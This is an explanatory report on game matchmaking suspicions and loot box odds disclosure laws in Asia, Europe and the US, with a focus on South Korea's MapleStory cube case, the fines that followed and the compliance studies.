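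Activision has considered letting players opt out of skill matching. According to Call of Duty (2024), it expected low- and mid-skill players to avoid a playlist without skill matching, leaving strong players with only each other. In October 2025, the studio Treyarch announced that Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would launch with "minimal skill consideration" as the default, PC Gamer reported, despite the warning in the 2024 paper that loosening skill matching would shrink the player base. A year later, the multiplayer director of Modern Warfare 4 told Kotzer (2026), in *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream*, that probably no system could satisfy everyone.

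Companies can be open about unusual matchmaking criteria. The makers of the shooter Arc Raiders match players partly on an "aggression rating" and have told players that only the fights they choose to start will affect it, as GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes it official* reported.

### What players infer from losing streaks

Many players of Marvel Rivals, a NetEase team shooter, came to believe that it used engagement-optimised matchmaking (EOMM). The A.V. Club's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* mentions an earlier matchmaking paper by NetEase employees, and sceptical players posted screenshots of the EnMatch paper. According to PC Gamer, the game's official account replied that Marvel Rivals "does not use EOMM". The EnMatch test is good evidence that NetEase could build such a system, but it took place in other games.

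The 2017 paper has also been quoted out of context. The A.V. Club repeated its statement that equal-skill matchmaking is "actually worst among all matchmaking schemes". Chen and colleagues wrote this about a special case, in which only the next result affects whether players quit, and two draws cause more quitting than a win and a loss. If the win and the loss cause more quitting, equal-skill matchmaking is the best scheme. In the game they studied, about 20% of matches ended in draws regardless of the skill gap, so if only the next result mattered, every pairing would lead to the same amount of quitting.

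Players also cite their own results as evidence, but streaks are common even when matches are perfectly even. PCGamesN gives the example of someone who loses three matches in a row and then gets better teammates. In even matches, half of all three-loss streaks will end with a win in the next match by chance alone. Longer streaks are also common. Activision points out that about 3% of players will lose any given five even matches in a row. Over 100 such matches, a player has about an 81% chance of at least one run of five losses.

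Ordinary skill-based matchmaking can produce the same pattern. A player who loses several matches drops in the ratings and meets weaker opponents, and one who wins several meets stronger ones. These swings can be large if the system adjusts ratings too quickly. To the player, this looks much like a system that gives them a win just before they give up.

A better test would compare players with the same skill rating but different recent results. Under skill-based matchmaking they should get similar opponents, whereas a system that minimises churn would often give easier ones to whoever was about to quit. The test requires the ratings and match histories of many players, and companies usually keep their internal ratings private.

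Players have tried to get around this by running their own experiments. A Call of Duty video maker, Xclusive Ace, compared a high-skill account with a deliberately bad one in Black Ops 7 and found that the good account consistently got slower connections. He concluded that the matchmaking had changed since the public test before launch. Dot Esports reported that Treyarch told him nothing had changed. Both the measurements and the reply could be accurate, because a system that gives skill a small weight may still send a strong player to a more distant server. Comparing two accounts after launch can show that skill affects matchmaking, but not whether its effect has grown since the public test.

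## The first rules on disclosing odds: Japan, China and the app stores, 2012 to 2020

Players who suspect rigged matchmaking have no published figure to compare their results with. Paid draws are easier to regulate because a company can publish the odds and others can check them. In 2012, however, Japan's government began by banning one type of draw and left the publishing of odds to the industry.

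### Complete gacha and the last missing item

Complete gacha, or *kompu gacha*, gave players a rare reward for collecting a full set of items available only through random draws. Each draw cost little, so players could easily underestimate the cost of the whole set.

Suppose that a set has n items, all equally likely, and that a player already has k of them. The chance that the next draw gives a new item is (n − k)/n, so getting one takes n/(n − k) draws on average. For a set of ten:

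| Items the player already has | Chance that the next draw is new | Average draws needed for a new item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 |

Adding up all ten steps gives 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3 draws. The last item takes about a third of them, and the last two take just over half. At a hypothetical 300 yen per draw, the first item costs 300 yen and the last costs 3,000 yen on average. Failed draws don't improve the odds of getting the last item, so someone who has already made 20 still needs ten more on average. About one player in 20 would need more than 50 draws to finish the set.

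A company can do all this with equal and honest odds, but it could do much worse with hidden ones. If nine of the items had an 11% chance each and the tenth had a 1% chance, the tenth would take 100 draws on average. A player who still lacked one item after 30 draws would have little reason to suspect unequal odds, because 37% of players would still be missing at least one item even if the odds were equal.

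Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency decided in May 2012 that complete gacha was illegal under existing law. The law on unjustifiable premiums already prohibited a sales method called "cards combination", according to The Next Web's *Japan's mobile gaming industry faces a ban on lucrative 'kompu gacha' games* (2012). Companies that kept using complete gacha would face penalties from 1 July, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Japan formalises 'complete gacha' ban*. *Far from Perfect Compliance* (Xiong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ban to the mechanic's deceptiveness and to concerns about children and gambling.

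After the decision, the share values of Gree and DeNA, two of the leading companies in the market, fell by a total of more than 200 billion yen, according to World Online Gambling Law Report (2012). The industry had started to regulate itself shortly before. According to the law firm Monolith Law Office, the large social game companies first agreed in April 2012 to measures such as spending limits for young users. In May they said they would abolish complete gacha.

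Ordinary gacha stayed legal, and the industry wrote its own rules for it. Through their liaison council, Gree, DeNA and four other companies jointly announced guidelines on what games should display and gave examples of forbidden complete gacha (ソーシャルゲームプラットフォーム連絡協議会, 2012). Three trade associations followed with guidelines between August 2012 and April 2016. Xiong and colleagues describe these codes as overlapping requirements to show the odds inside the game. Most bind only the members of the association that wrote them. Those members are mainly Japanese companies, but foreign companies also run popular games in Japan.

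The government still had concerns. A 2016 opinion from its Consumer Commission, *スマホゲームに関する消費者問題についての意見*, said that electronic lotteries in smartphone games generally appeal strongly to gambling instincts. The Commission acknowledged the industry's efforts, asked companies to respond sincerely to complaints, and said it would keep watching.

### China asks for the odds and the results

China made disclosure a legal duty through a Ministry of Culture notice issued in December 2016, which took effect on 1 May 2017. Companies had to publish the name, properties, content, quantity and probability of every item players could draw, either on the game's official website or on a dedicated page. The information had to be true.

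They also had to publish the results of customers' draws prominently, while protecting players' privacy, and keep a record for government inspection for at least 90 days. This comes from a forum user's translation, which MCV's *Game makers now need to reveal their drop rates for loot boxes* printed in full. The law firm Broad & Bright's *China Ministry Of Culture Released New Regulation On Online Game Operation* (2017) gives a similar account.

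The records could have made the published odds much easier to verify. A popular game produces far more than the 2,000 or so draws needed to tell 1% odds from 0.5%. Over a million draws, a prize with 1% odds should come up about 10,000 times, give or take 200. If the company had secretly halved the odds, the prize would come up about 5,000 times, and an inspector with the complete log would see the difference. A public feed showing only some of the results would be much less useful, because nobody could count the losing draws.

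The notice also told companies not to require or encourage players to spend money or virtual currency on random draws. It told them to offer the same items in another way, such as direct purchase. Taken literally, the first rule would have ended the loot box business. But most games had players exchange virtual items or points for draws, which the notice did not explicitly forbid, according to the lawyers 许, 何 and colleagues (2023), in *万流归海 新章重塑*.

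They also write that the government repealed the notice in August 2019, after responsibility for online games had moved to another agency, but that companies kept publishing odds as regulators required. A draft regulation of December 2023 would have made disclosure a formal rule again, required companies to set "reasonable" odds and numbers of draws, and banned selling random draws to minors. Chinese game companies' share prices fell sharply, and the draft later disappeared from the regulator's website, as GamesIndustry.biz's *China removes proposed bans on monetisation tactics from government website* reported.

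### App stores and South Korea's industry code

In December 2017 Apple began to require all games on its iPhone and iPad store to disclose the odds for loot boxes worldwide. Google added a similar rule for its Play store in 2019. App stores are well placed to enforce such rules because they can remove a game even if its maker has no office in the buyer's country. But *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that Apple did not appear to enforce its rule actively.

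South Korea relied on an industry code until a statute replaced it in 2024. The Korea Game Industry Association, whose members included NCSoft, Nexon and Netmarble, required disclosure of odds, and a separate self-regulation body reported monthly on games that failed to comply. In early 2020 the country's Fair Trade Commission planned to make disclosure compulsory by law. In *"Only Chinese Games Benefit"*, Bu reported the industry's objection that the law would bind Korean companies while foreign ones ignored it.

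The objection had some basis. The self-regulation body had listed the Chinese game Gun Age and Clash Royale 14 times each for not disclosing their odds. Clash Royale's Finnish maker, Supercell, was mostly owned by China's Tencent. Being listed apparently did not bother these companies much. However, the reports covered whether a game published odds, not whether the odds were accurate. South Korea later fined Nexon, a member of the association, for secretly lowering odds.

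### How many games disclose, and where

The legal researcher Leon Xiao and colleagues have checked compliance in several markets by playing the highest-earning games and looking for the odds. For the Chinese study, they took 100 of the top iPhone games in June 2020 and played each for up to 40 minutes. If they found no loot box, they spent up to two hours searching for videos and screenshots of one. They found loot boxes in 91 games and examined the disclosure for one box in each.

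They found odds for 87 of the 91 games (95.6%), but only five games (5.5%) showed the odds automatically on the page where players bought the box. Another 12 made them reasonably prominent, for example with a button labelled "probabilities", bringing the total to 17 (18.7%). Thirty-five games published odds only on their websites, and most website disclosures were in a list of news posts, where newer posts pushed them down.

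Some of the other disclosures were very hard to find. In one game, the player had to tap a picture of an incense burner. In another, the player had to ask a customer-support bot about "probabilities" in English, because asking in Chinese did not bring up the odds. All this may have been legal, since the notice included little about how companies should present the odds.

Xiao and colleagues treat the Chinese notice as law in force at the time of their study, but according to the lawyers, the government had repealed it ten months earlier. If the lawyers are right, the 95.6% measures how common disclosure had become, not compliance with that notice. Apple's rule also applied to every game in the sample. But the notice probably caused some of the disclosures, because companies had posted some of them before Apple's rule existed and a few cited Chinese law as the reason.

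Later studies checked every loot box that the researchers could find in an hour of play, and the results look much worse on this measure:

| Market and date of sample | Games with loot boxes, out of 100 | Gave odds for at least one box | Gave odds for every box found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, June 2020 | 91 | 95.6% | Not measured |
| Japan, August 2025 | 91 | 90.1% | 41.8% |
| Taiwan, September 2025 | 93 | 89.2% | 36.6% |

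The figures for Japan come from Xiong and colleagues, who contrast them with an earlier study that found odds disclosed in 100% of Japanese games. They also cite disclosure rates in Britain, which relies on industry rules, of 59% for at least one box and 13.3% for all boxes. In *What are the odds?*, Xiao, Henderson and Newall likewise found lower compliance with Western self-regulation than the 95.6% they had found in China. But disclosure rates are not always higher where the law requires disclosure. Japan also relies on industry codes for ordinary gacha, and its rates are slightly higher than those in Taiwan, where disclosure is a legal duty.

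Taiwan's rule is stricter about format. A company must give the odds of each item as a percentage, so it can't write "very low" or give a single figure for a whole category of prizes. *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) found that only 24.7% of games with loot boxes disclosed odds this way for every box. Taiwan also requires a warning that buying a draw does not guarantee a particular item, and 23.7% of the games displayed one anywhere. Genshin Impact did not display the warning, although its terms and conditions stated that the company should.

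Even Japan's ban does not seem to have eliminated complete gacha. Xiong and colleagues suspected it in four of their 100 games, including Gossip Harbor, in which players earn rewards by completing sets of cards from random packs. Players get the packs by spending extra stamina, which they can buy with real money. These are the researchers' suspicions, not findings by the Consumer Affairs Agency.

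### Whether players use the figures

Much less is known about how disclosure affects players. Xiao and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had assessed whether publishing loot box odds was effective. Their own study could not test this, since doing so would require an experiment or data from companies.

People who follow the industry expected disclosure to affect spending. MCV thought that companies with very low odds might sell fewer boxes, and an industry insider told Bu that compulsory disclosure would "inevitably influence" how players thought about spending, but neither had data. A company that shared their expectation would have a reason to publish its odds where few buyers would see them. The findings of Xiao and colleagues are consistent with that motive, although carelessness would also explain some of them.

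The effect on a typical player might also be a poor guide to the effect on revenue. Xiao and colleagues cite records of loot box openings in one popular game in mainland China. The top 1% of spenders accounted for 26.3% of the game's loot box revenue, and the top 10% accounted for most of it. If published odds mainly deter occasional buyers, total spending would hardly change.

Disclosed odds can also be hard to understand. A player who reads that each item in a set of ten has a 10% chance could work out that collecting the whole set takes an average of about 29 draws, but few people would. The Chinese and Taiwanese rules require disclosure of each item's probability but leave buyers to do this calculation themselves.

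Pity systems raise a player's odds after a run of losses, which makes disclosed odds harder to understand. In the 2020 Chinese sample, companies disclosed at least one pity system in 60 of the 91 games, but often without stating exactly how much the odds would rise. Players of these games can correctly believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely, which is normally false. Xiao and colleagues worry that players could carry this belief over to games without pity systems, or to gambling, though they had no evidence that anyone does.

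### What a published figure is worth

The case for disclosure holds even if few people read the figures. Once a company has published odds of 1%, secretly cutting the real odds to 0.5% is a misrepresentation, and one employee, competitor or persistent player who notices can report it to a regulator. In Japan, misleading displays can lead to an official order and a surcharge. *ゲーム・eスポーツ分野における景品表示法の問題* (2023), a legal article on games and consumer law, adds that the Consumer Affairs Agency also names the company publicly, and that this may start a boycott because players are especially sensitive about gacha.

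Publishing the rules can also reveal unusual ones. Xiao and colleagues found one Chinese game, based on the manga One Piece, that gave each box a 0.5% chance of a top prize but allowed no more than two such prizes in a purchase of ten boxes. They considered this the first known case of a rule that lowers a buyer's odds, after King and colleagues had found similar ideas in patents. Without the limit, a buyer would win three or more top prizes in only about one of every 70,000 such purchases, so the rule barely reduces a buyer's chances. It also applied to every buyer, unlike the patented systems.

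The weak point of these rules is that published odds are hard to verify. Xiao and colleagues could not check whether the odds they found were accurate, because that would have required the game's code, the company's data or a very large number of purchases. They did notice that the probabilities in some lists did not add up to 100%. Simple addition would have revealed these errors, yet the lists were still online.

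Players have occasionally uncovered hidden rules, such as an undisclosed pity system in the card game Hearthstone, which they found by analysing large samples of their own purchases. This was easier to detect than a small cut in the odds, because a prize that reliably arrives after a certain number of failures leaves a visible pattern, and because the system was the same for every player. If a company gave half its players 1.5% odds and the other half 0.5%, the overall results would match the published figure of 1%, and even an inspector with the complete log would have to compare individual players to detect the difference.

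## South Korea: the MapleStory case and the disclosure law, 2018 to 2026

The clearest official finding that a games company secretly cut the odds of a paid item comes from South Korea and concerns the cube, which Nexon sold in its online role-playing game MapleStory. A piece of equipment can have up to three bonus abilities, called potential options, and a cube replaces them with random new ones. Players who want a particular combination keep buying cubes until they get it. Each cube cost about 2,000 won, and cubes brought in about 30% of the game's revenue.

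### Equal odds, worse odds and no chance at all

Nexon introduced the cube in May 2010 with every option equally likely. According to the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces both consumer and competition law, the company made popular options rarer that September. From August 2011 to March 2021, some of the most popular results could not appear. KED Global reports that Nexon did not tell players about these changes and announced in August 2011 that the cube's structure had not changed.

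The impossible results seem to have been combinations that repeated a popular option. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed*, Nexon said when it lifted the restriction in 2024 that up to three duplicates could now appear together.

Some combinations were impossible to get at any price, so players who wanted one kept spending until they gave up or settled for something worse.

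The KFTC also found evidence that Nexon's silence was deliberate. The Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine* quotes an internal explanation that the change was "something users can discover through adventure". In another internal message, staff were told not to answer customers quickly, because quick answers would only bring more questions sooner.

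On 3 January 2024 the KFTC ordered Nexon to stop such conduct and fined it 11.642 billion won (about $8.9 million), the largest fine ever under South Korea's e-commerce consumer protection law. The order also covered another Nexon game, Bubble Fighter, in which the company had worsened the odds of an item used in a bingo event and issued false notices about it.

A KFTC official said the size of the fine reflected the cube's importance to the game, the length of the violation and Nexon's earlier record. In 2018 the KFTC had fined Nexon 939 million won for false information about lottery-type items in its shooter Sudden Attack. Some cube results were already impossible at the time, and Nexon left them that way for about three more years.

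The KFTC provisionally estimated that Nexon earned 550 billion won from cubes between September 2010 and March 2021. The 2024 fine was about 2% of that amount. Players would have bought many of those cubes even without the deception, so the total is not the profit from the deception. Nobody has published an estimate of that profit.

These findings concern the odds of a product Nexon sold to all its players. They are not evidence that the company gave different players different odds.

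### What exposed the cube

For most of this period, players had no published odds to compare their results with. Nexon says it began publishing odds voluntarily in 2021, before the law required it. According to the Korea Times (2024), the changes were discovered that same year. The KFTC opened its investigation in March 2021, the month the violation ended. This timing suggests that Nexon's own disclosure exposed the problem, though complaints from players may have pushed Nexon to publish the odds.

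The KFTC could then obtain documents that players could not see. In court, the KFTC's lawyer cited internal documents about the need to conceal the change, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Claims "Retroactive Regulation" vs. KFTC Asserts "Consumer Deception"*. Such documents can help establish whether anyone intended a result never to appear, while statistics can show only that it never does.

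Nexon's draw records would also have made the zero probability obvious. At 2,000 won each, 550 billion won buys 275 million cubes, and in that many draws even a combination with a one-in-a-million chance should have come up about 275 times.

### Refunds

On 9 January 2024, six days after the fine, MapleStory's managers announced that they would stop selling cubes. Players would instead reset their equipment's abilities with currency earned in the game, and could still use any cubes they already had.

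Compensation took longer. The Korea Consumer Agency ran a collective mediation for about 5,800 players, and Nexon accepted the result. The payments came to about 21.9 billion won, the largest amount ever from a collective mediation in South Korea (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, *Antitrust Litigation 2025*). That total probably includes payments to players who had not applied, since Nexon told The Asia Business Daily that it was compensating them too. Nexon paid nearly twice as much in compensation as it did for the fine, and the two together come to about 6% of the cube sales.

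One player sued Nexon separately over 11 million won spent on items in the game. An appeal court found that the company had acted deceptively but ordered it to return only 5% of the money, or 550,000 won. In November 2024 the Supreme Court let that decision stand, in its first ruling on suspected manipulation of item odds by a Korean games company.

Jeon and colleagues say that the appeal court chose 5% after considering the nature of the game, the player's motives and the scale of the purchases. They take the case as a sign that judges may set a reasonable sum when nobody can calculate the exact loss. The loss would be hard to calculate here because it depends on what each player was hoping for, and the records show only what they drew. A player who wanted only an impossible combination got nothing from any of the cubes, while one who wanted any improvement may have got most of what they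 paid for.

The Supreme Court dismissed Nexon's appeal because the company's arguments were not valid grounds for appeal under the law on small claims. The dismissal left the finding of deception in place, but the court did not need to set its own rule on secret changes to odds.

### Can a company deceive by saying nothing?

Nexon also sued to cancel the KFTC's order and fine, mainly on the grounds that no law at the time required it to publish odds. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Faces 11.6 Billion Won Fine for 'Probability Manipulation'*, the company argued that no games anywhere in the world disclosed odds between 2010 and 2016, and that the fine was a retroactive punishment. The claim about other games is overstated, because Japanese trade associations began writing codes on displaying odds in 2012. But Nexon is right that it had no specific legal duty to publish odds in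 South Korea then.

Hwang Sung-ki, a law professor who gave an opinion in the KFTC's proceedings, also made an argument about incentives. He thought it disproportionate to punish companies for not publishing earlier odds when they had disclosed later ones voluntarily. If he is right, the fine could discourage companies from disclosing their odds. This worry was more serious before 2024, when disclosure was still voluntary.

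In the Seoul High Court, Nexon argued that it had only omitted information, and that no evidence showed the omission misled anyone. It also argued that because the KFTC does not object to Nexon keeping the original odds secret, keeping quiet about a change to them cannot be deceptive. The KFTC replied that hiding a change that hurts buyers is deceptive whether or not the company had to publish the odds. It said the deception continued for as long as Nexon kept selling cubes to people who did not know about the change, which matters because Nexon also argues that the KFTC acted too late.

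I find Nexon's argument much stronger for some dates than for others.

The published findings indicate that Nexon changed the odds without telling players between September 2010 and August 2011. Whether that silence counts as deception is legally debatable. In August 2011, however, Nexon falsely told players that nothing had changed. That statement is not acceptable just because the company could have lawfully stayed silent, so the retroactivity argument does little to excuse the next nine and a half years.

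In its decision, the KFTC said Nexon had lured consumers by deceptive methods, which leaves room to dispute whether Nexon's silence caused anyone to buy. At a hearing in March 2026, a judge asked whether it would be simpler to say that Nexon had used deceptive methods in the sales themselves, according to Inven Global's *Nexon's MapleStory Appeals Fine as Seoul High Court Resumes Hearing in April*.

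The court has repeatedly put off its decision. It first planned to rule on 17 December 2025, then on 28 January 2026, but reopened the case on 27 January. After more argument in April, it scheduled the ruling for 22 July, then moved it to 2 September. NewsTomato's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기* (2026) quotes Lee Cheol-woo, a lawyer who has represented MapleStory players, as saying that such delays are unusual when neither side has asked for them. Lee expected that the judges were giving more thought to reducing the fine than to cancelling it entirely. Another expert thought the retroactivity argument might have some merit.

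The court did not issue its ruling in September either. The day before a hearing on 28 October, 정 (2026), *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로*, reported that the court had reopened the case again and scheduled that hearing. No judgment has been reported since, so the legality of the record fine is still undecided.

### What companies must now publish

The argument about whether a duty existed applies only to old conduct. An amendment to the Game Industry Promotion Act has required companies to publish odds since 22 March 2024. Later amendments added other duties and remedies:

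| In force from | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 22 March 2024 | Companies must publish the odds of paid random items |
| 1 August 2025 | Courts can award players up to three times their losses, and companies must prove that a violation was neither deliberate nor negligent |
| 23 October 2025 | Large overseas companies must appoint a domestic agent |

Summaries sometimes confuse the dates of the disclosure duty and the rules on damages. A 2026 guide by the law firm Shin & Kim dates the disclosure duty to August 2025. Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025) dates the rules on damages to 31 January 2025, which is probably when the government promulgated them, six months before they took effect.

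The disclosure duty covers items that players buy directly or indirectly. A box bought with game currency counts if players can buy the currency with money, even when they can also earn it for free. Items that players can get only for free are exempt. Shin & Kim list three types of item that the law covers:

- capsules, which contain other items chosen at random
- upgrades, which randomly change the type, grade or performance of an item the player already has
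- combinations, in which the player merges items, at least some of them paid for, and gets a random result

The cube would count as an upgrade. A law that covered only boxes with prizes inside might not have applied to it, even though the cube works like a slot machine and earned more than half a trillion won.

Companies must show the odds on the screen where players buy, view or use a random item, and post them on their website in searchable form. They should normally give the odds as percentages. Advertisements must say that the game contains random items. Before changing any of the required information, a company must announce the change and its date in the game and on its website. If this rule had applied in 2010, Nexon would have had to announce its plan to make popular options rarer, and players could have stopped buying cubes before the change took effect.

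In December 2025 the Game Rating and Administration Committee (GRAC), the regulator that checks these disclosures, published a casebook of violations. Companies must give separate odds for every item in a bundle and every item within a grade, so a single figure for all "epic" items is not enough. The duty also covers dice rolls and roulette wheels, which some companies had apparently not treated as random items.

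### Odds that change from one draw to the next

South Korea allows companies to change the odds based on a purchase or an earlier result, but they must publish how the odds change. For a pity system, the company must state the conditions, such as the number of failed draws, and give separate odds for draws before and after the player meets them. If the odds also rise gradually before then, it must publish by how much. The casebook mentions companies that had not properly disclosed their starting odds or the conditions that changed them.

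Disclosing only the average odds can mislead players. Suppose each of the first ten boxes a player buys has a 5% chance of containing a prize. If all ten fail, the chance rises by five percentage points with each further box, to 10% on the eleventh, 15% on the twelfth and so on. A player who keeps buying until they win needs 10.7 boxes on average, the same as at flat odds of 9.3%. A company could truthfully advertise 9.3% as the average, but someone planning to buy only ten boxes would then expect a 62% chance of a prize, when the real chance is 40%.

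Shin & Kim describe an unnamed Korean company that sold boxes for about five years without disclosing that players had to open a certain number before they had any chance of getting a particular item. The company said the omission was an honest mistake. The KFTC fined it anyway, because the law on electronic commerce does not require intent or negligence.

At a briefing on 10 July 2026, GRAC explained how to disclose odds that depend on the individual. Yoon & Yang's *GRAC Steps Up Enforcement Against Overseas Game Companies* (2026) reports that a company whose odds follow a fixed rule should publish that rule. If the odds depend on factors specific to the user, the company should show the probability in real time. Companies whose systems are too complicated for either method can ask GRAC for advice.

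Of these rules, the real-time requirement comes closest to addressing the personalised odds that King and colleagues found described in patents. A company that gave a heavy spender a 0.5% chance and a new player a 1% chance would have to show each player their own odds, and the two could compare them. The heavy spender might still not learn why their odds were lower. The casebook tells companies to disclose the conditions that change the odds, but the reported guidance on user-specific odds mentions only the resulting probability. Neither the casebook nor the guidance forbids a company from giving heavy spenders worse odds, provided it discloses those odds.

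Such figures could also be checked, at least in bulk. If each draw has its own displayed probability, the expected number of prizes is the sum of those probabilities. Someone who makes 400 draws at 0.5% and 600 at 1% should expect 2 + 6 = 8 prizes. A regulator could compare this sum with the number of prizes actually awarded over millions of draws, and do the same separately for heavy spenders.

### A difference of one symbol

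Published odds can still be wrong. Shin & Kim report a recent controversy in which an unnamed major Korean company displayed a probability condition as "X or less" but set it internally to "less than X". The company offered full refunds on all affected products.

Suppose a game draws a whole number from 1 to 100 and promises a prize for 5 or less, which is a 5% chance. If the code requires a number less than 5, the chance is 4%, and the company gives away a fifth fewer prizes than it promised. Similarly, if the best value an item can have is X but the code requires a value less than X, no player can get the best value.

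A programmer can easily make this mistake by typing one symbol instead of another, and from outside it looks the same as a deliberate cut. The full refund was far more than the 5% that the MapleStory player won in court. It came after the disclosure law and the threat of triple damages, though the company may also have wanted to protect its reputation.

According to Shin & Kim, the KFTC fined another company for misrepresenting the odds during a promotional event. The KFTC describes false odds as a "dark pattern", but it punishes them under the general ban on deceiving consumers. South Korean law has specifically regulated six dark patterns since February 2025, including hidden renewals and preselected options, but none of the six concerns odds.

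### How many games comply

In *Better than Industry Self-Regulation*, Xiao and Park checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in South Korea after the law took effect. They found paid loot boxes in 90 games, of which 76 (84.4%) disclosed the odds. Most disclosures could have been more prominent or easier to reach. They nevertheless recommend that countries relying on industry codes adopt an actively enforced law.

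The figure is well above Britain's 59% but below Japan's 90.1%. Both countries leave the disclosure of odds to industry codes, so the figure supports the claim in Xiao and Park's title only against some of those codes. Their better argument is that South Korean regulators enforce the rules. The regulators monitor games, act on players' complaints and have fined several companies for publishing false or misleading odds. A count of disclosures would miss this benefit, because it would include false odds.

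GRAC's own numbers look much worse. It told the July 2026 briefing that the violation rate among overseas companies rose from 67% in 2024 to 72% in 2025. Companies disclosed only some of their odds in 40% of violations and none in 14%. The rest included lesser faults. For example, GRAC expects companies to give probabilities to four decimal places and to publish them on the website as well as in the game.

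These rates are consistent with Xiao and Park's findings, because the two samples differ and a game that publishes most of its odds in the wrong format discloses odds but still breaks the rules. The rise from 67% to 72% could also reflect stricter checking. It is weak evidence about the domestic agent rule, which began only in late October 2025.

The domestic agent rule addressed Korean companies' old complaint about foreign competitors. It applies to overseas companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won worldwide or at least 1,000 downloads a day in South Korea. The agent handles disclosure duties, and the company is responsible for the agent's violations. By July 2026, 80 of the 81 companies covered had appointed one. But the law was unclear about who could be an agent and required little supervision, and critics said that many appointments were a formality, according to iNews24's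 *국내 게임 대리인 지정 실효성 강화* (2026).

### Making false odds expensive

For ordinary players, the main obstacle is that each has lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Even with triple damages, a court that again valued the loss on 11 million won of purchases at 5% could award at most 1.65 million won, or roughly $1,200. The change in the burden of proof may matter more, because players cannot see the company's code or internal messages and could rarely prove negligence.

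GRAC opened a relief centre for loot box victims on 27 February 2026, where it plans to mediate disputes as well as investigate them. Judging by the MapleStory case, which led to thousands of refunds through mediation but only one through the lawsuit, mediation could suit players better than going to court.

Members of the National Assembly have also tried to raise the penalties. Breaking the disclosure law leads first to an order to correct the problem. Ignoring that order is punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. A bill by Kim Seong-hoi, a member of the governing Democratic Party, would allow fines of up to 3% of revenue, or up to 1 billion won, for missing or false odds. The bill's stated reason is that companies can earn more from manipulation than they risk in penalties.

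Inven Global's *Loot Box Crackdown?* describes the objections. The culture ministry wanted to see how triple damages worked first, and worried about punishing companies twice, since the KFTC can already fine them for deception. The industry association complained that the bill did not define revenue, so a fine might be based on sales unrelated to the violation. The size of the fine would depend heavily on that definition. On the cube sales alone, 3% would have been 16.5 billion won, more than the KFTC's fine but less than Nexon paid in refunds.

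President Lee Jae-myung has asked for tougher action, including the immediate recovery of profits from manipulated odds, but the 3% bill does not appear to have passed. On 1 October 2026, the Assembly passed an amendment to the Game Industry Promotion Act that merged two other bills, by Cho Seung-rae and Kim Jae-won. The main provisions listed in iNews24's *해외 게임사 국내대리인 지정 실효성 강화* (2026) do not include a fine based on revenue.

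The October amendment requires overseas companies that have a Korean subsidiary to appoint it as their agent, and requires all overseas companies to train and supervise the agent they appoint. It also lets the government order internet services to block or restrict a game whose maker ignores an order to correct its odds. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, in April 2027 at the earliest.

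A case from the same month suggests that threatening to restrict a game's distribution works. The maker of an overseas game, *영혼 인도자: 신의 이름으로*, had ignored six requests from GRAC to correct its disclosures. GRAC then publicised the case and prepared to restrict the game's distribution once formal proceedings ended on 27 October. The company replied on 9 October and had made all the corrections a week later, according to iNews24. Repeated public listings under the old industry code had apparently achieved much less.

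Until now, GRAC has mostly checked what games display. The amendment lets GRAC and the culture ministry demand records when they suspect a violation or receive a complaint. According to iNews24, the law firm Yulchon expects these records to include the actual odds settings, the history of changes to them and the logs of items given to players. GRAC could then compare the published odds with the real ones without waiting for a company to admit a discrepancy.

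However, a company that withholds records without good reason, or hands over false ones, faces a fine of at most 10 million won, the price of 5,000 cubes. A company with records like Nexon's might well prefer to pay the fine rather than hand them over.

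## From disclosing odds to restricting sales: the United States and Europe, 2018 to 2026

South Korea lets companies sell random items if they publish accurate odds, but Belgium tried to stop the sales altogether. In April 2018 its Gaming Commission concluded that selling loot boxes without a gambling licence was a crime. This was fairly easy to conclude under Belgian law, where a game of chance needs only a stake, an element of chance and a win or loss of any kind. In Britain the prize must be money or something worth money, so a costume that players cannot sell does not count. Companies that kept selling in Belgium risked a fine of up to €800,000, and their managers risked up to five years in prison. These penalties doubled if minors played.

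Some large companies obeyed. Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency for its FIFA card packs in Belgium in early 2019, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games. But Leon Xiao, who led several of the disclosure studies, checked Belgium's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in 2022 and found that 82 still made money from random draws. In similar counts in China, Japan and South Korea, where companies may sell loot boxes, 90 or 91 games out of 100 had them. The counts come from different years and different charts, so even that small gap may not be due to the ban.

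In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Xiao blames weak enforcement, not the idea of a ban. The regulator had threatened to prosecute but was not actively checking games, and players could easily get around some companies' technical blocks. Xiao argues that an unenforced ban can do harm, because companies that obey it lose customers to those that don't, and parents may wrongly assume that the remaining games contain no loot boxes.

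The Dutch gambling regulator threatened Electronic Arts with penalties of up to €10 million over FIFA packs, but the country's highest administrative court overturned the decision in March 2022. The court reasoned that opening packs was part of a larger game of skill, not a separate game of chance.

Regulators can apply consumer law without deciding what counts as gambling. *Feedback to EU Commission Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a submission to the European Commission, cites earlier cases in which authorities used existing EU law on unfair practices against misleading scarcity claims, time-limited offers and direct appeals to children in games. It adds that "significant difficulties remain" in addressing the full range of harms from game design.

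### Genshin Impact and the price of a prize

The United States has no federal law on loot boxes. A 2019 Senate bill would have banned loot boxes and pay-to-win sales in games aimed at minors, but it never came to a vote. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. On 17 January 2025 it announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind Genshin Impact, which trades as HoYoverse.

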